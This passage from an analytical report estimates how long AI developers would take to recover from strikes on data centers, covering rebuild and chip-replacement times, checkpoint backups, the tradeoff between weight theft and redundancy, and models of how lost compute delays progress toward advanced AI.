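| Country | Months from approval to running chips |
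|---|---|
| UAE, before any delay from the war | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

Build times for individual projects vary widely. OpenAI had the 147-megawatt first phase of one Texas data center running in 13 months. A smaller data center in Mumbai opened six years after its owner bought the land, although that period includes early planning that the national figures leave out. For the UAE, the Carnegie paper also considers a short war that adds six months to the baseline, for a total of 28 months, and a long one that adds a year, for a total of 34. The fighting had disrupted ports that handle building materials, and it may have made skilled workers harder to attract.

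A rebuild can be quicker than a new project because the owner already has the land, most of the permits and perhaps a working connection to the electricity grid. The connection may be the most valuable of these, because developers wait about three years for one in Scotland and sometimes five or more elsewhere in the UK. If the connection survives the strike, the owner doesn't have to wait for a new one.

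But before ordering parts for a rebuild, the owner has to get into the wrecked site, make it safe and find out what still works. Amazon's early updates mentioned talks with local authorities, the safety of its staff, and repairs to the buildings, cooling and power systems. The company took more than six months to conclude that it could not recover some of its data. A government might also insist on a stronger building. By September the UAE was considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, and building one would take longer than replacing a roof.

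Power equipment can take longer to replace than the building. A large data center needs transformers to lower the grid's voltage, switchgear to control and protect the circuits, and generators for backup. Manufacturers build the largest transformers to order, and the wait can exceed a year when demand is high. An owner with many projects may be able to avoid that wait by taking equipment intended for another site, though this would delay the other project. Amazon, for example, plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, so it must have a lot of equipment on order.

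Some owners could also generate power on site instead of waiting for the grid. The Carnegie estimates already include projects that do this, which is one reason they are shorter than typical grid queues. If a strike destroyed a substation, an analyst who used the wait for a new grid connection to predict the outage might therefore overestimate it.

Damage estimates can easily overlook cooling. Kahn notes that cooling units and generators are often exposed, and that a data center can stop working even if nothing hits its server halls. The repair may then consist of replacing outdoor machinery, but the job is much larger if fire or water has reached the halls. Many AI racks have liquid coolant running close to the chips, and staff have to clean and test the pipes before safely turning the machines on. Analysts might not be able to tell these cases apart from satellite pictures, although the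 repair times could differ by many months.

### Chips

The chips are the most expensive part of an AI data center but often not the slowest to replace. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that chips usually arrive at the end of construction. This makes sense for the owner, since a chip in an unfinished building earns nothing and loses value as better ones come out.

Installing replacement chips still takes time. The Texas data center received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and was running an estimated 100,000 by December, drawing more than 200 megawatts. Construction and deliveries may have limited the pace, so those six months may reflect more than installation time. Still, they suggest that filling a very large site takes months, even for a well-funded owner with a good supplier.

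A simple formula gives the wait for replacements. If a project needs *N* chips, has *S* usable ones in reserve and can obtain *r* new ones a month, then

months to replace the chips = (*N* − *S*) ÷ *r*,

or zero if the reserve is large enough. For example, a developer that needs 100,000 chips, has 20,000 in storage and can get 20,000 a month would wait four months. (These numbers are invented.)

Each term is hard for an outsider to estimate. *N* depends on how many chips survived, which is hard to judge from the state of the roof. Some chips may work perfectly after a fire in the next hall, and others may fail weeks after getting wet.

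The reserve *S* may be small, because companies have little reason to buy chips before they can use them. But according to the Carnegie paper, operators may commit to longer contracts with fixed delivery dates, so chips could pile up in warehouses when a site's power is late. Such a stockpile would help a developer whose chips had burned but whose building still worked. It would do little for a developer that had lost its building, because the stored chips were already waiting for a building with power.

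The delivery rate *r* depends on the supply of memory and packaging as well as on how many chips a factory can make. A specialized plant has to package each AI processor with stacks of fast memory, so if memory or packaging is short, making more processors doesn't yield more finished chips. Manufacturers have usually promised their output already, so a quick replacement for one customer means a late delivery for another. A government could order a supplier to put the damaged project first, but a developer without that help would have to outbid its competitors or wait.

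### Moving the work instead

The fastest way to replace a destroyed cluster is often to use another that is already running. The second cluster has a building, power, cooling and tested chips, so the developer doesn't have to rebuild anything or wait for new electrical transformers. The developer does have to stop the second cluster's current work, load the software and data, and check that everything works. To resume the interrupted training run, it also needs a copy of the run stored off-site.

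Most of Amazon's customers recovered in roughly this way, by resuming work elsewhere. The Gulf sites were still out of normal service long afterward. The customers' task was usually easier than moving a frontier training run would be, because a large training run can't be spread across many small groups of ordinary servers the way a bank's mobile app can. A developer whose other clusters are too small, or use a different type of chip, might need months to adapt its software, and its training might run more slowly afterward.

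A developer could also rent another company's cluster, but there may not be much to rent. The head of a company that works with Amazon told Haranas in September that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity is. So spare capacity matters less than the capacity a developer can take from other uses. A company that serves millions of users could slow or limit that service and give the chips to its most important training run. Losing the site would then make the product worse for the public, but might not delay the run by much.

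The chance of finding a substitute cluster differs widely between countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that the US had about 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI computing power in 2025 and the European Union less than 5 percent. Google held about a quarter of the world total. A large American company might therefore find a second cluster within its own business. A European developer might have to look abroad, where it would depend on another government's permission and another company's prices.

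### From parts to a range

As with any setback, the slowest requirement mostly sets the date, since the owner can order transformers and chips while builders are still clearing the site. But some steps have to wait, because nobody can install chips in a hall without a roof or test them without power. As an approximation,

site recovery time = time to gain access and survey the site + the longest of (building and cooling, power equipment, chips) + time to install and test.

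An assessor could give each part a short and a long estimate. The following numbers are invented, for a large site that a strike has completely wrecked in a country with good access to chips:

| Part of the rebuild | Short estimate (months) | Long estimate (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Access and survey | 1 | 3 |
| Building and cooling | 9 | 18 |
| Power equipment | 6 | 20 |
| Chips | 3 | 6 |
| Installation and testing | 2 | 4 |

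With the short estimates, the site is back after 1 + 9 + 2 = 12 months, and the building determines the date. With the long estimates, it is back after 3 + 20 + 4 = 27 months, and the power equipment determines the date. This range is at least plausible, since it includes the 13 months of the Texas project and the 24 months that the Carnegie paper gives for a typical American project. Getting the chips three months sooner wouldn't bring the site back any earlier in either case.

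A range built this way is too wide if the parts are independent, because they are unlikely to all go well or all go badly. In a war they may not be independent, since a closed port delays transformers, pipes and chips together, and another attack delays all the work on the site. The long estimate then deserves more weight than it would after an accidental fire.

The range of 12 to 27 months still describes only the site. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the developer can move its work to another cluster within two months, and a 30 percent chance that it must wait 12 to 27 months for a suitable one. Using 2 months for the fast case and 20 for the slow case, the average wait is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 20 = 7.4 months. But a delay of about seven months is one of the least likely outcomes, so it would be more honest to report the two possibilities separately.

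Evidence about the developer's other clusters may therefore be more useful than more pictures of the wreckage. Even if new pictures narrowed the repair estimate from 12–27 months to 18–20, the assessor would still not know whether the wait was two months or a year and a half. The assessor also needs to revise the estimate regularly. Amazon's experience suggests treating the owner's early figures as minimums, though this is a single case.

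### When chips are scarce

Replacement can take longer for a country that can't easily buy chips. The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. A country under such controls may still have domestic chips, older imports, smuggled chips or rented capacity abroad, but it can't count on ordering 100,000 of the best chips and receiving them within months.

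If the developer at the same wrecked site has lost 100,000 chips and has none in reserve, deliveries of 25,000 a month would replace them in four months, well before the building is ready. Deliveries of 2,500 a month would take 40 months. At that rate the whole recovery takes between 43 and 47 months, and repairing the building quickly makes almost no difference. In practice the developer would start sooner with a smaller cluster. After 20 months it would have half of its chips, which might be enough for a slower run or a less ambitious model.

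Surviving chips are therefore worth much more to this developer. If 60,000 of the 100,000 still work, it has to replace only 40,000, which takes 16 months, and its recovery time falls to between 19 and 27 months. For the developer with ample deliveries, 60,000 surviving chips save money but no time, because it has to wait for the building and the power equipment anyway. Two collapsed halls that look identical in photographs could thus lead to quite different delays, depending on how many chips the owners can recover and how many they can buy.

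Export controls slow only some parts of the recovery. A country with plenty of electricity and too few chips may have powered halls standing partly empty, so a developer could move salvaged chips into one without waiting for construction. A country with plenty of chips but crowded grids is short of powered halls instead. Moving work to an existing cluster is still the quickest option in both countries, but the one under export controls has fewer clusters to choose from and loses more when it interrupts one.

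The attacker can also change these conditions after the strike. Blocking chip supplies for months or years, as Hendrycks and Khoja discuss, would lower *r*. This would matter a great deal to a developer with a finished building and no chips to put in it, but little to one still waiting for a power transformer, at least until the transformer arrived.

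## What survives when a data center is destroyed

A developer can move an interrupted training run to another cluster only if a copy of the run survives, and some of Amazon's customers in the Gulf had no surviving copy of their data. AI developers save their work more often than most companies because a large cluster has several machine failures a day. But these copies are meant for recovering from those failures, and any stored in the same building would be lost if the whole building burned down.

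### What a checkpoint contains

During a large training run, thousands of chips process different pieces of data and pool their results, and the software then adjusts the model's weights before the next step begins. MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, points out that a single failed component can therefore stall the whole cluster. Frequent checkpoints limit the loss to minutes of work.

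The weights make up only a small part of a checkpoint. Developers usually train large models with a version of Adam, a procedure that keeps two running averages for every weight and uses them to decide how far to change it. The software typically also keeps a more precise copy of each weight. Commonly, the working weight takes 2 bytes, the precise copy 4, and the two averages 4 each, or 14 bytes per weight in total. Some systems save a little more, so 16 is a reasonable rough estimate.

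Published figures are close to this. MLCommons puts a checkpoint for a model with a trillion parameters at 15 terabytes, of which 13.2 terabytes are optimizer state. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection, describes the training of a model with 501 billion parameters. A full checkpoint from the main part of that run was 7.7 terabytes, or about 15 bytes per parameter.

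A checkpoint also has to record how far the run had progressed, which takes up almost no space. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the step number, the planned changes in learning rate and the state of the random number generators. Reflection's checkpoints also record the position in the training data, so that a resumed run doesn't repeat or skip material.

### How often developers save, and where

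The older standard example is Meta's Llama 3 training run, which had 419 failures in 54 days on about 16,000 chips, or one every three hours. Reflection restarted Beam's main run 103 times in 21.9 days on 6,144 chips, or about once every five hours. The run typically took 9.7 minutes to complete its first new step. The cluster then needed about another half hour to return to 90 percent of its normal speed, so a typical restart delayed the run by about an hour.

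Losses on this scale are tolerable. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a three-month job on 9,600 chips spent up to 97 percent of its time on productive training. Reflection's figure was 77 percent over its whole run and 92 percent near the end, after its engineers had fixed several problems.

Developers save copies of a model often during training so that they lose little work at each failure. MLCommons calculates that a cluster of 16,000 chips should save about every nine minutes, and one of 100,000 chips every minute and a half. ByteDance's system can save after every training step while slowing training by less than 1 percent. It does this by keeping the copies close to the chips, which makes them fast to write but also puts them in the same building.

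Software usually saves checkpoints in several places. It first copies the state of the run from the chips to the memory or drives of their host machine. It may then put a second copy on another machine in the cluster, and it periodically sends one to a separate storage system. In tests of one such design, *TierCheck* (2026), loading a checkpoint took about 5 seconds from a machine's own memory, 10 from another machine's, and just under 20 from remote storage.

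The outer layers of storage get new copies less often. In *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, Lockwood (2025) analyzed 85,000 checkpoints from 40 large training runs for VAST Data, which sells storage. He inferred that developers save frequently to local drives and copy to shared storage only often enough to cover the rare loss of a whole machine. In one run, which trained a model with 800 billion parameters, a checkpoint reached shared storage every 40 minutes.

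An analyst could easily misread these figures. "Remote" storage is separate from the chips but may be in the next hall, so a developer that truthfully reports saving every few minutes could still lose everything in a fire if every copy is on site. The loss from a strike depends on how often the developer sends a copy off site, and it has no technical reason to base that schedule on its failure rate.

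How long the developer keeps old copies also matters. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests saving a checkpoint every 5 to 10 minutes and keeping only the last three, which covers half an hour at most. That is enough to recover from a broken chip. But if someone had secretly corrupted the run weeks before, the developer would need a much older copy to make the return to a good version that Abecassis expects.

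### Getting a copy out of the building

A model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bytes each, has a checkpoint of 16 terabytes, or 128 trillion bits. A link that carries 100 gigabits per second can transfer that in about 21 minutes. Real transfers run somewhat below the rated speed, but a large data center could still easily send out a copy every day, or even every hour.

Slower links would also be enough. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind trained a model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which it says existing internet links between data centers can reach. At those speeds, a 16-terabyte checkpoint would take between 7 and 18 hours to transfer. A developer could still keep a daily copy off-site, although this would leave little time to use the link for anything else.

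Whether an off-site copy exists depends mostly on the developer's policy. A training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and a few drives cost very little, so an analyst should probably assume that a well-run company has a copy. But organizations sometimes neglect backups they could easily afford.

In September 2025, a fire at a data center of South Korea's National Information Resources Service in Daejeon destroyed 96 systems. TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* reports that 95 of them had backups. The exception was G-Drive, which held 858 terabytes of work files. Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire* reports that 125,000 officials used it. G-Drive reportedly had no backup because it was too large, yet 858 terabytes would cross a 100-gigabit-per-second link in about 19 hours if the drives could supply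 the data that fast.

The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* found that the agency's remote backups at a second center covered only some of its systems, though the agency's own statements would have led an outsider to expect wider coverage. Having copies of data also didn't bring services back immediately. Six days after the fire, the agency had restored 110 of the 647 affected systems, according to The Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire*.

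An attacker would find it hard to learn what off-site copies a developer makes. A nightly transfer of 16 terabytes looks much like any other encrypted traffic between two data centers, and pictures of the site don't show it. The developer's practice could also change quickly, since a developer that had seen missiles hit Amazon's buildings might start making off-site copies the same week.

### How much work is lost

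Suppose a run has 40 days left when a strike destroys its cluster, and the last off-site copy is a day old. The developer has to repeat the lost day, so 41 days of work remain. On an equal cluster, the setback to the run is one day plus the time needed to move. On a cluster a quarter the size, the same work takes 164 days, so the setback is 124 days plus the time needed to move.

In general, if *R* is the number of days left, *L* the days of work lost, *s* the speed of the new cluster compared with the old one, and *m* the days needed to move, then

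setback to the run = *m* + (*R* + *L*) ÷ *s* − *R*.

The formula also covers the case in which no copy survives. If the run had already lasted 60 days, the developer has to repeat all 60. The table leaves out the time needed to move:

| Last surviving copy | Setback on an equal cluster | Setback on a quarter-size cluster |
|---|---|---|
| One day old | 1 day | 124 days |
| One week old | 7 days | 148 days |
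| None (60 days of work lost) | 60 days | 360 days |

With a recent copy, nearly all the delay comes from the smaller cluster. Perfect backups would cut the delay only from 124 days to 120. Losing every copy but finding an equal cluster would delay this developer by 60 days, about half as long as keeping the copy but having to use the smaller cluster. An analyst with limited time should therefore usually look into substitute clusters before backups. This applies less to a nearly finished run, which has the most work to lose and needs little more computing.

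The figure of 60 days for repeating a run from the start may be too high, because the staff already know which settings work and which faults to expect. At Reflection, for example, about 73 percent of a run's time went into work that counted toward the final model before engineers relaunched it with their fixes, and about 92 percent did afterwards. If the 60 lost days had run at the lower rate and the repeat ran at the higher one, the repeat would take about 48 days.

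Part of a checkpoint may also survive, for example if staff sent an unfinished version of the model to another site for testing, with its weights but no optimizer state. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026), which covers training on the Aurora supercomputer, reports that such a copy is an eighth the size of a full checkpoint and that training can restart from it with the optimizer state reset to default values. The model may get worse for a while after the restart. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that the errors of Ling 2.0, a Chinese model, increased over the first 1,000 steps after a switch, and attributes this partly to not loading the optimizer state and partly to a change of data. This setback is small compared with repeating 60 days of training.

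A training run spread over several sites might not stop at all if one is destroyed. In the method Douillard describes, separate groups of chips each train their own copy of the model and occasionally exchange updates. Training continued when the researchers took whole groups offline. A run that lost one of four equal sites would continue at three-quarters speed, so 40 remaining days of work would take about 53. It would have to repeat almost no work and would not need to move to another site.

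So far the evidence for this comes from small models. Google trained one with 12 billion parameters across the four regions, and the failures in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) were simulated. In *Gemini* (2023), Google had already reported training its largest model at the time across multiple data centers. That run kept all its chips synchronized, so losing a building would have interrupted it, but the other buildings would probably still have held the weights.

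### What else survives

A finished model usually exists in more places than an unfinished one, because a company with many customers runs it at several sites. If the company has published the weights, as Reflection has for Beam, no strike can destroy them. A surviving model can also help train its successor. Reflection trained the final version of Beam partly by having it imitate two specialized models, and a developer could similarly train a new model to imitate an older one. The developer would still have to redo whatever made the new model better.

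Training data is larger than a checkpoint but still easy to copy. Beam was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 4 bytes per token, that is about 95 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit link could transfer in a little over two hours. Reflection kept the prepared data in Google's cloud storage and copied it to the cluster for the run, so the cluster didn't hold the only copy. A developer whose data comes from its own laboratory may not keep a copy elsewhere.

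Code and experimental results are also often stored in several places. Reflection sent detailed measurements from the run to cloud storage, and its engineers recorded every failure and repair in a shared logbook. A team with records like these could redo a lost run and avoid the mistakes made the first time.

Knowledge of methods is probably the hardest thing for a strike to destroy. RAND researchers who study how to protect such knowledge from spies write that it is hard to centralize because it exists in code, documents, messages and people's memories. Most of it would therefore survive the loss of a building. A strike could kill the technicians on site, but their knowledge of that site's machines would be less useful elsewhere.

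### When the file is not enough

Loading the saved file is a small part of restarting a run. In one restart that Reflection measured, it took 12 percent of the time between the failure and the next completed step. Reflection's engineers knew that cluster well, and most of its machines were still working. At a new site, they would probably also try the run at a smaller scale first.

Changing to a different type of chip adds more work. Chips round numbers slightly differently, and their software may carry out the same operation differently. These tiny differences can build up over many thousands of steps. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) reports that when the developers of another Ling model moved between platforms, they first checked that the basic operations worked, but the two versions still learned noticeably differently. The developers had to find and remove every source of difference. *Training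 Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), on another Chinese model, describes a similar divergence that the developers found and fixed before their main run.

Developers can solve this problem. After similar work on Ling 2.0, the average difference between chip types was within a thousandth. But a developer that has already trained on both types can switch much faster than one that starts the work after a strike. This advantage matters most in a country under export controls, where a developer may lose a cluster of imported chips and have only domestic ones to replace it.

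The new cluster may also have a different number of chips, in which case the software has to divide the saved state differently. Reflection resized one training job several times without losing progress, but at ByteDance, mistakes in redividing the state have made jobs hang.

Reflection wrote its own training framework, job scheduler, checkpointing service and fault detector. The code for such internal tools probably survives, but a working installation also depends on settings, passwords and network addresses. Small problems can stop a run even in normal times, and one of Reflection's jobs crashed because its login credentials had expired. If the developer encrypts its backups, it can't use them if the only key was destroyed with the building.

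Reinforcement learning has more parts to reconnect after a strike. The model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the model learns from the scores. Reflection used about 10,500 chips for four weeks. Most ran the model's attempts, while a smaller group updated the weights. The attempts took place in disposable test environments spread over more than 20 clusters in four regions. For some tasks, a second model judged the results.

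Little of this work would be lost if a recent checkpoint survived. The checkpoints were 14.5 terabytes, larger than in the main run, but the software saved one every two steps. When a fault took out several racks, the run lost about 7 percent of one batch of attempts. Most of the test environments would also survive the destruction of any one site. But the developer would have to connect a new training cluster to all these services and find enough chips to run the model's attempts. A cluster with only enough chips to update the weights would sit idle much of the time because it would have too few attempts to train on.

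Recovery time is hard to estimate. Reflection's restarts took minutes because its engineers had prepared for broken machines, but no frontier developer is known to have rebuilt a training run after losing a whole site. The six weeks in an earlier example seems plausible for a prepared company with the same type of chip available. A company that has never moved a run could take much longer.

### Few copies or many

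Each extra copy of a model can also be stolen. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a rival who stole a developer's weights could erase what may be years of advantage. A summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells lists poorly monitored extra copies among the ways weights could be stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but such thefts could easily stay secret.

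Much of the thinking on how to prevent theft goes back to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It defines five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes draft rules for reaching that level by 2028 or 2029, written with input from people at several leading labs.

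Under the draft, the most sensitive models stay in "weight enclaves," each inside a single facility. Hardware limits how much data can leave, so even an undetected intruder could not send the weights out in a reasonable time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes from it.

A limit on outbound bandwidth that slows the theft of model weights would also stop backups over the network. Suppose a developer wants the theft of a trillion-parameter model to take at least a year. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights come to 2 terabytes, so outbound traffic has to be limited to about half a megabit per second. A full checkpoint is eight times larger and would take eight years to send at that rate.

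Thiergart and colleagues don't forbid off-site copies, and they count availability among the goals of security. A developer could have several enclaves and carry larger files between them on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that such deliveries could be made daily for training across several sites. After a strike, the developer could then still have a day-old copy elsewhere, but only if staff had gone through the security procedures and made the trip every day. With weekly trips, a strike could destroy up to a week of work.

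International agreements could also reduce the number of copies of a model's weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses keeping the weights in a small number of places, such as the data center where the model was trained and perhaps a few others, so that inspectors could monitor all its use. The model would then be easier to destroy.

Keeping more copies raises the risk of theft but lowers the risk of losing every copy. Suppose each copy has a 2 percent chance of theft and a 30 percent chance of destruction in a war, and that these chances are independent. With *n* copies, the chance that someone steals at least one is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, and the chance that the developer loses all of them is 0.3ⁿ.

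| Copies | Chance of at least one theft | Chance of losing every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 30% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 9% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 0.8% |

The numbers are invented, but other numbers would show a similar pattern. Each new copy adds about the same risk of theft, but the added protection against destruction shrinks quickly. A second copy is therefore very valuable, while a fourth may not be worth having. A developer more worried about theft than about a strike might reasonably keep only two copies.

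The chances of losing each copy wouldn't be independent. An insider with access to one copy may have access to all of them, and an attacker who knows about two sites may strike both at once. A copy in another country would be safer from that kind of attack, but it would be under another government's control.

Encryption eases the tradeoff between keeping more backups and limiting the risk of theft. If the developer stores the backups and the keys separately, a thief has to get both. But the developer also needs both to restore the backups, so it still has to decide how many copies of the keys to keep.

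## How lost computing power turns into lost time

The delay to a single interrupted training run depends mostly on the speed of the substitute cluster, but the delay to a country's whole AI effort depends on growth in compute. AI compute is growing so quickly that the chips due to arrive in the next year may equal all those in use today, so the effect of even a strike that destroys nearly everything can fade within a few years.

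### A worked example

Suppose a country has 100 units of compute, which doubles every 12 months, and a strike destroys 90 percent of it. If new chips keep arriving on the original schedule, the country will add 100 units over the next year. It will have added 90 of them after about 11 months, which brings it back to its old level.

The country is still behind where it would have been without the strike. One measure of this is the lag, or how much earlier the country would have had its current amount of compute if the strike hadn't happened. On the day of the strike it has 10 units, the same as about 40 months earlier. Two years later it has 310 units instead of 400, and without the strike it would have passed 310 about 4.4 months earlier.

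If *d* is the doubling time, *f* the share destroyed and *t* the time since the strike, then

lag = −*d* × log₂(1 − *f* × 2^(−*t*/*d*)).

The term *f* × 2^(−*t*/*d*) is the share of the planned compute that is missing. It halves with every doubling time, because the planned total doubles while the number of destroyed chips stays the same. The logarithm converts the remaining share into a number of doublings, and multiplying by *d* converts those into months.

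| Months after the strike | Compute as a share of the original path | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 39.9 |
| 6 | 36% | 17.5 |
| 12 | 55% | 10.3 |
| 24 | 78% | 4.4 |
| 36 | 89% | 2.1 |

The setback to a goal differs from the lag on a given day. The country had just reached 100 units when the strike came, so a project that needs 100 units has to wait 11 months. A project that needs 400 units would have had them after 24 months and now gets them after about 27.5, a setback of about 3.5 months. An analyst could truthfully report a lag of 40 months on the first day, but no goal that still lay ahead is delayed by nearly that long.

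Measured growth is faster than in this example. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports in its *Data Insights* series that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, as of November 2026, which means it doubled about every nine months. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant.

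Individual developers can grow faster than the world does. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year in 2024 and 2025, which means it doubled every six months. The doubling time makes a large difference to the effect of losing 90 percent:

| Doubling time | Old level returns after | Lag on the day of the strike | Lag two years later |
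|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.6 months | 19.9 months | 0.5 months |
| 9 months | 8.3 months | 29.9 months | 2.0 months |
| 12 months | 11.1 months | 39.9 months | 4.4 months |
| 24 months | 22.2 months | 79.7 months | 20.7 months |

If the build-out slowed down, the same strike would do more lasting harm. The formula slightly overstates the later lags because it treats the destroyed chips as if they would have been used forever, even though their owners would have retired some within a few years.

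### When the loss persists

The example assumes the strike has no effect on later deliveries. At the other extreme, new chips arrive in proportion to the ones that survived. A company might pay for next year's chips with the income from this year's, so that with a tenth of the chips it can afford only a tenth of the order. Its compute still doubles every year, but from 10 units instead of 100. The lag is then −*d* × log₂(1 − *f*), which doesn't depend on time, so the company stays 40 months behind for good.

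Most cases would probably fall in between. If the strike destroys 90 percent of the compute and also halves all later deliveries, the country has 160 units after two years instead of 400, a lag of about 16 months. The part of the lag caused by the destroyed chips keeps shrinking, but the cut in deliveries stops the total from ever falling below 12 months, because a country that receives half as many chips is always about one doubling behind.

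An analyst would want to know who pays for the next chips. A government with a fixed budget, or a large company with other income, could stay close to its original schedule. A start-up that depends on investors might not, even if it lost a smaller share of its compute.

### From chips to ability

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect the abilities of AI models. It measures ability by "time horizon," a metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

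Their theory has two equations:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

In the first equation, the time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by algorithm quality *A*. In the second, algorithms improve at a rate that depends on the compute used for experiments, *E*, and on how much harder new ideas become to find as the old ones run out. Neither equation includes researchers' labor, a strong assumption that rules out a runaway improvement in software alone.

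Between 2019 and 2025, both compute and the time horizon grew at steady rates. Whitfill and colleagues show that, given the two equations, these rates must be proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the time horizon. As a check, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single straight line on logarithmic scales explained about 91 percent of the variation, or 95 percent after they adjusted for how efficiently each model had used its training compute. They don't consider the test decisive, because the gains seemed to level off for the largest models and the test covered only two families.

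They then applied the theory to OpenAI's own projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. In this scenario, models reach one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80 percent reliability on such tasks seven years late. Although the scenario involves no destruction, it suggests that a lasting slowdown in deliveries could delay a developer far longer than a single large loss.

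The proportional rule can't be used directly for a strike. Taken literally, it would mean that suddenly losing 90 percent of compute makes AI much less capable, as if researchers had forgotten their methods and every finished model had vanished. Whitfill and colleagues leave out the period of adjustment after a change in compute, which includes the months after a strike.

Their second equation is still useful on its own. We can apply it to the earlier example, in which deliveries continue as planned, by assuming that experiments get a constant share of compute and that λ is 1. On the day of the strike, the developer's methods are exactly as good as they would have been without it. After a year they are about six and a half months behind the original path, because the staff have run fewer experiments. The gap peaks at seven months, about 17 months after the strike. After three years the methods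 are still 4.6 months behind, while the stock of chips is only two months behind.

The delay to a new model would fall between the two lags, depending on how much of its improvement was expected to come from better methods. An analyst who counted only replacement chips would declare recovery complete too early.

More recent evidence casts some doubt on the strict link between compute and ability, because ability has been growing faster without a similar speedup in the growth of the world's compute. METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with seven months in the earlier trend. The best public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. At the faster pace, they would reach one-month tasks (about 167 working hours) before the end of 2027, well ahead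 of both dates in the OpenAI scenario.

One possible explanation is that AI systems now do part of the research, which is labor that the two equations omit. That would make experimental compute less of a bottleneck, although these systems also run on chips, so a strike would reduce how many could run. METR's newer tasks also differ from the old ones, and the leading developers' compute has grown faster than the world's, so this isn't a clean test.

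### A model of strikes on compute

A quantitative model published in 2026 simulates strikes on American and Chinese compute and estimates how long they would delay each country. Delaney, whose six-month threshold predates the model, mentored the project, and Khoja and Abecassis commented on it. The author describes the full method and its limitations in an appendix to a longer paper, and has released the code and an interactive version of the model.

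The model works in four steps:

1. The user sets a goal, expressed as the effective compute needed to train a certain kind of AI. The two main goals come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers, and superintelligence.
2. A forecast by Romeo Dean gives the growth of the world's compute, and data from Epoch AI give each country's share and how it is spread among sites. The author puts China's share at about 14 percent and lowers it to 9 percent by the time of the strike, on the assumption that the US will have closed off some of China's access to chips.
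3. The AI Futures Project's model of software progress converts growth in compute into better algorithms.
4. A strike changes the path of a country's compute, and the model calculates the resulting setback to the goal.

Users can vary the share of national compute destroyed, whether the chip supply is hit too, whether the attacks continue, and whether the government pools the remaining compute. The model doesn't estimate whether an attacker could cause that much destruction.

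A strike on data centers alone that destroys 50 to 90 percent of existing compute delays the goal very little. As the worked example shows, each year brings more new compute than the last, so the lost chips would soon have been a small part of the total.

The longest delay from an attack on chip supply alone is nearly ten times as long. Losing the most advanced plants for making and packaging chips would, by one estimate, remove more than 90 percent of new compute for years. The delay is much shorter if the attack comes late, when the developer has already installed most of the chips it needs. States would probably have clear evidence of dangerous AI only at about that stage.

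Destroying existing chips and disrupting chip supply together causes a peak delay not much longer than disrupting supply alone, but the delay shrinks less if the attack comes later. A developer that has lost its existing chips depends more on new ones, so the shortage still matters when the developer is closer to its goal.

**Continued destruction.** In this scenario the attacker destroys 90 percent of compute and then 90 percent of whatever the country adds each month, while chip production is also down. This causes much longer delays than a single attack. In the worked example, even if chip production were unaffected, the country would always have a tenth of its planned compute and would stay 40 months behind. The attacker would have to keep bombing the country for years to achieve this.

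The author estimates an overall delay of roughly one to five years. For an attack in the last year before superintelligence, the delay was at most three years in every scenario, because by then algorithms improve so quickly that they make up for missing hardware. The delay could also be shorter than one year, since an attack on data centers alone has little effect and pooling can reduce the delay further.

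These results support Abecassis, who expected strikes to delay AI development rather than prevent it, but they don't refute Hendrycks and Khoja, who might be satisfied with a two-year delay. But the author doubts the time would be worth much. Multi-year delays would require hitting dozens of sites in a nuclear-armed country, and the survivors would probably spend the delay racing harder, in better-protected facilities and with less interest in safety.

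### Pooling what survives

A government could respond by pooling compute, which means taking it from other users and giving it to the leading developer. In the model, this developer receives nine-tenths of the surviving compute and of all compute built later, and uses all of its share for AI research and training. Pooling nearly cancels the delay from a combined attack on data centers and chip supply. After an attack on chip supply alone, the leading developer can end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime, which would make the setback negative.

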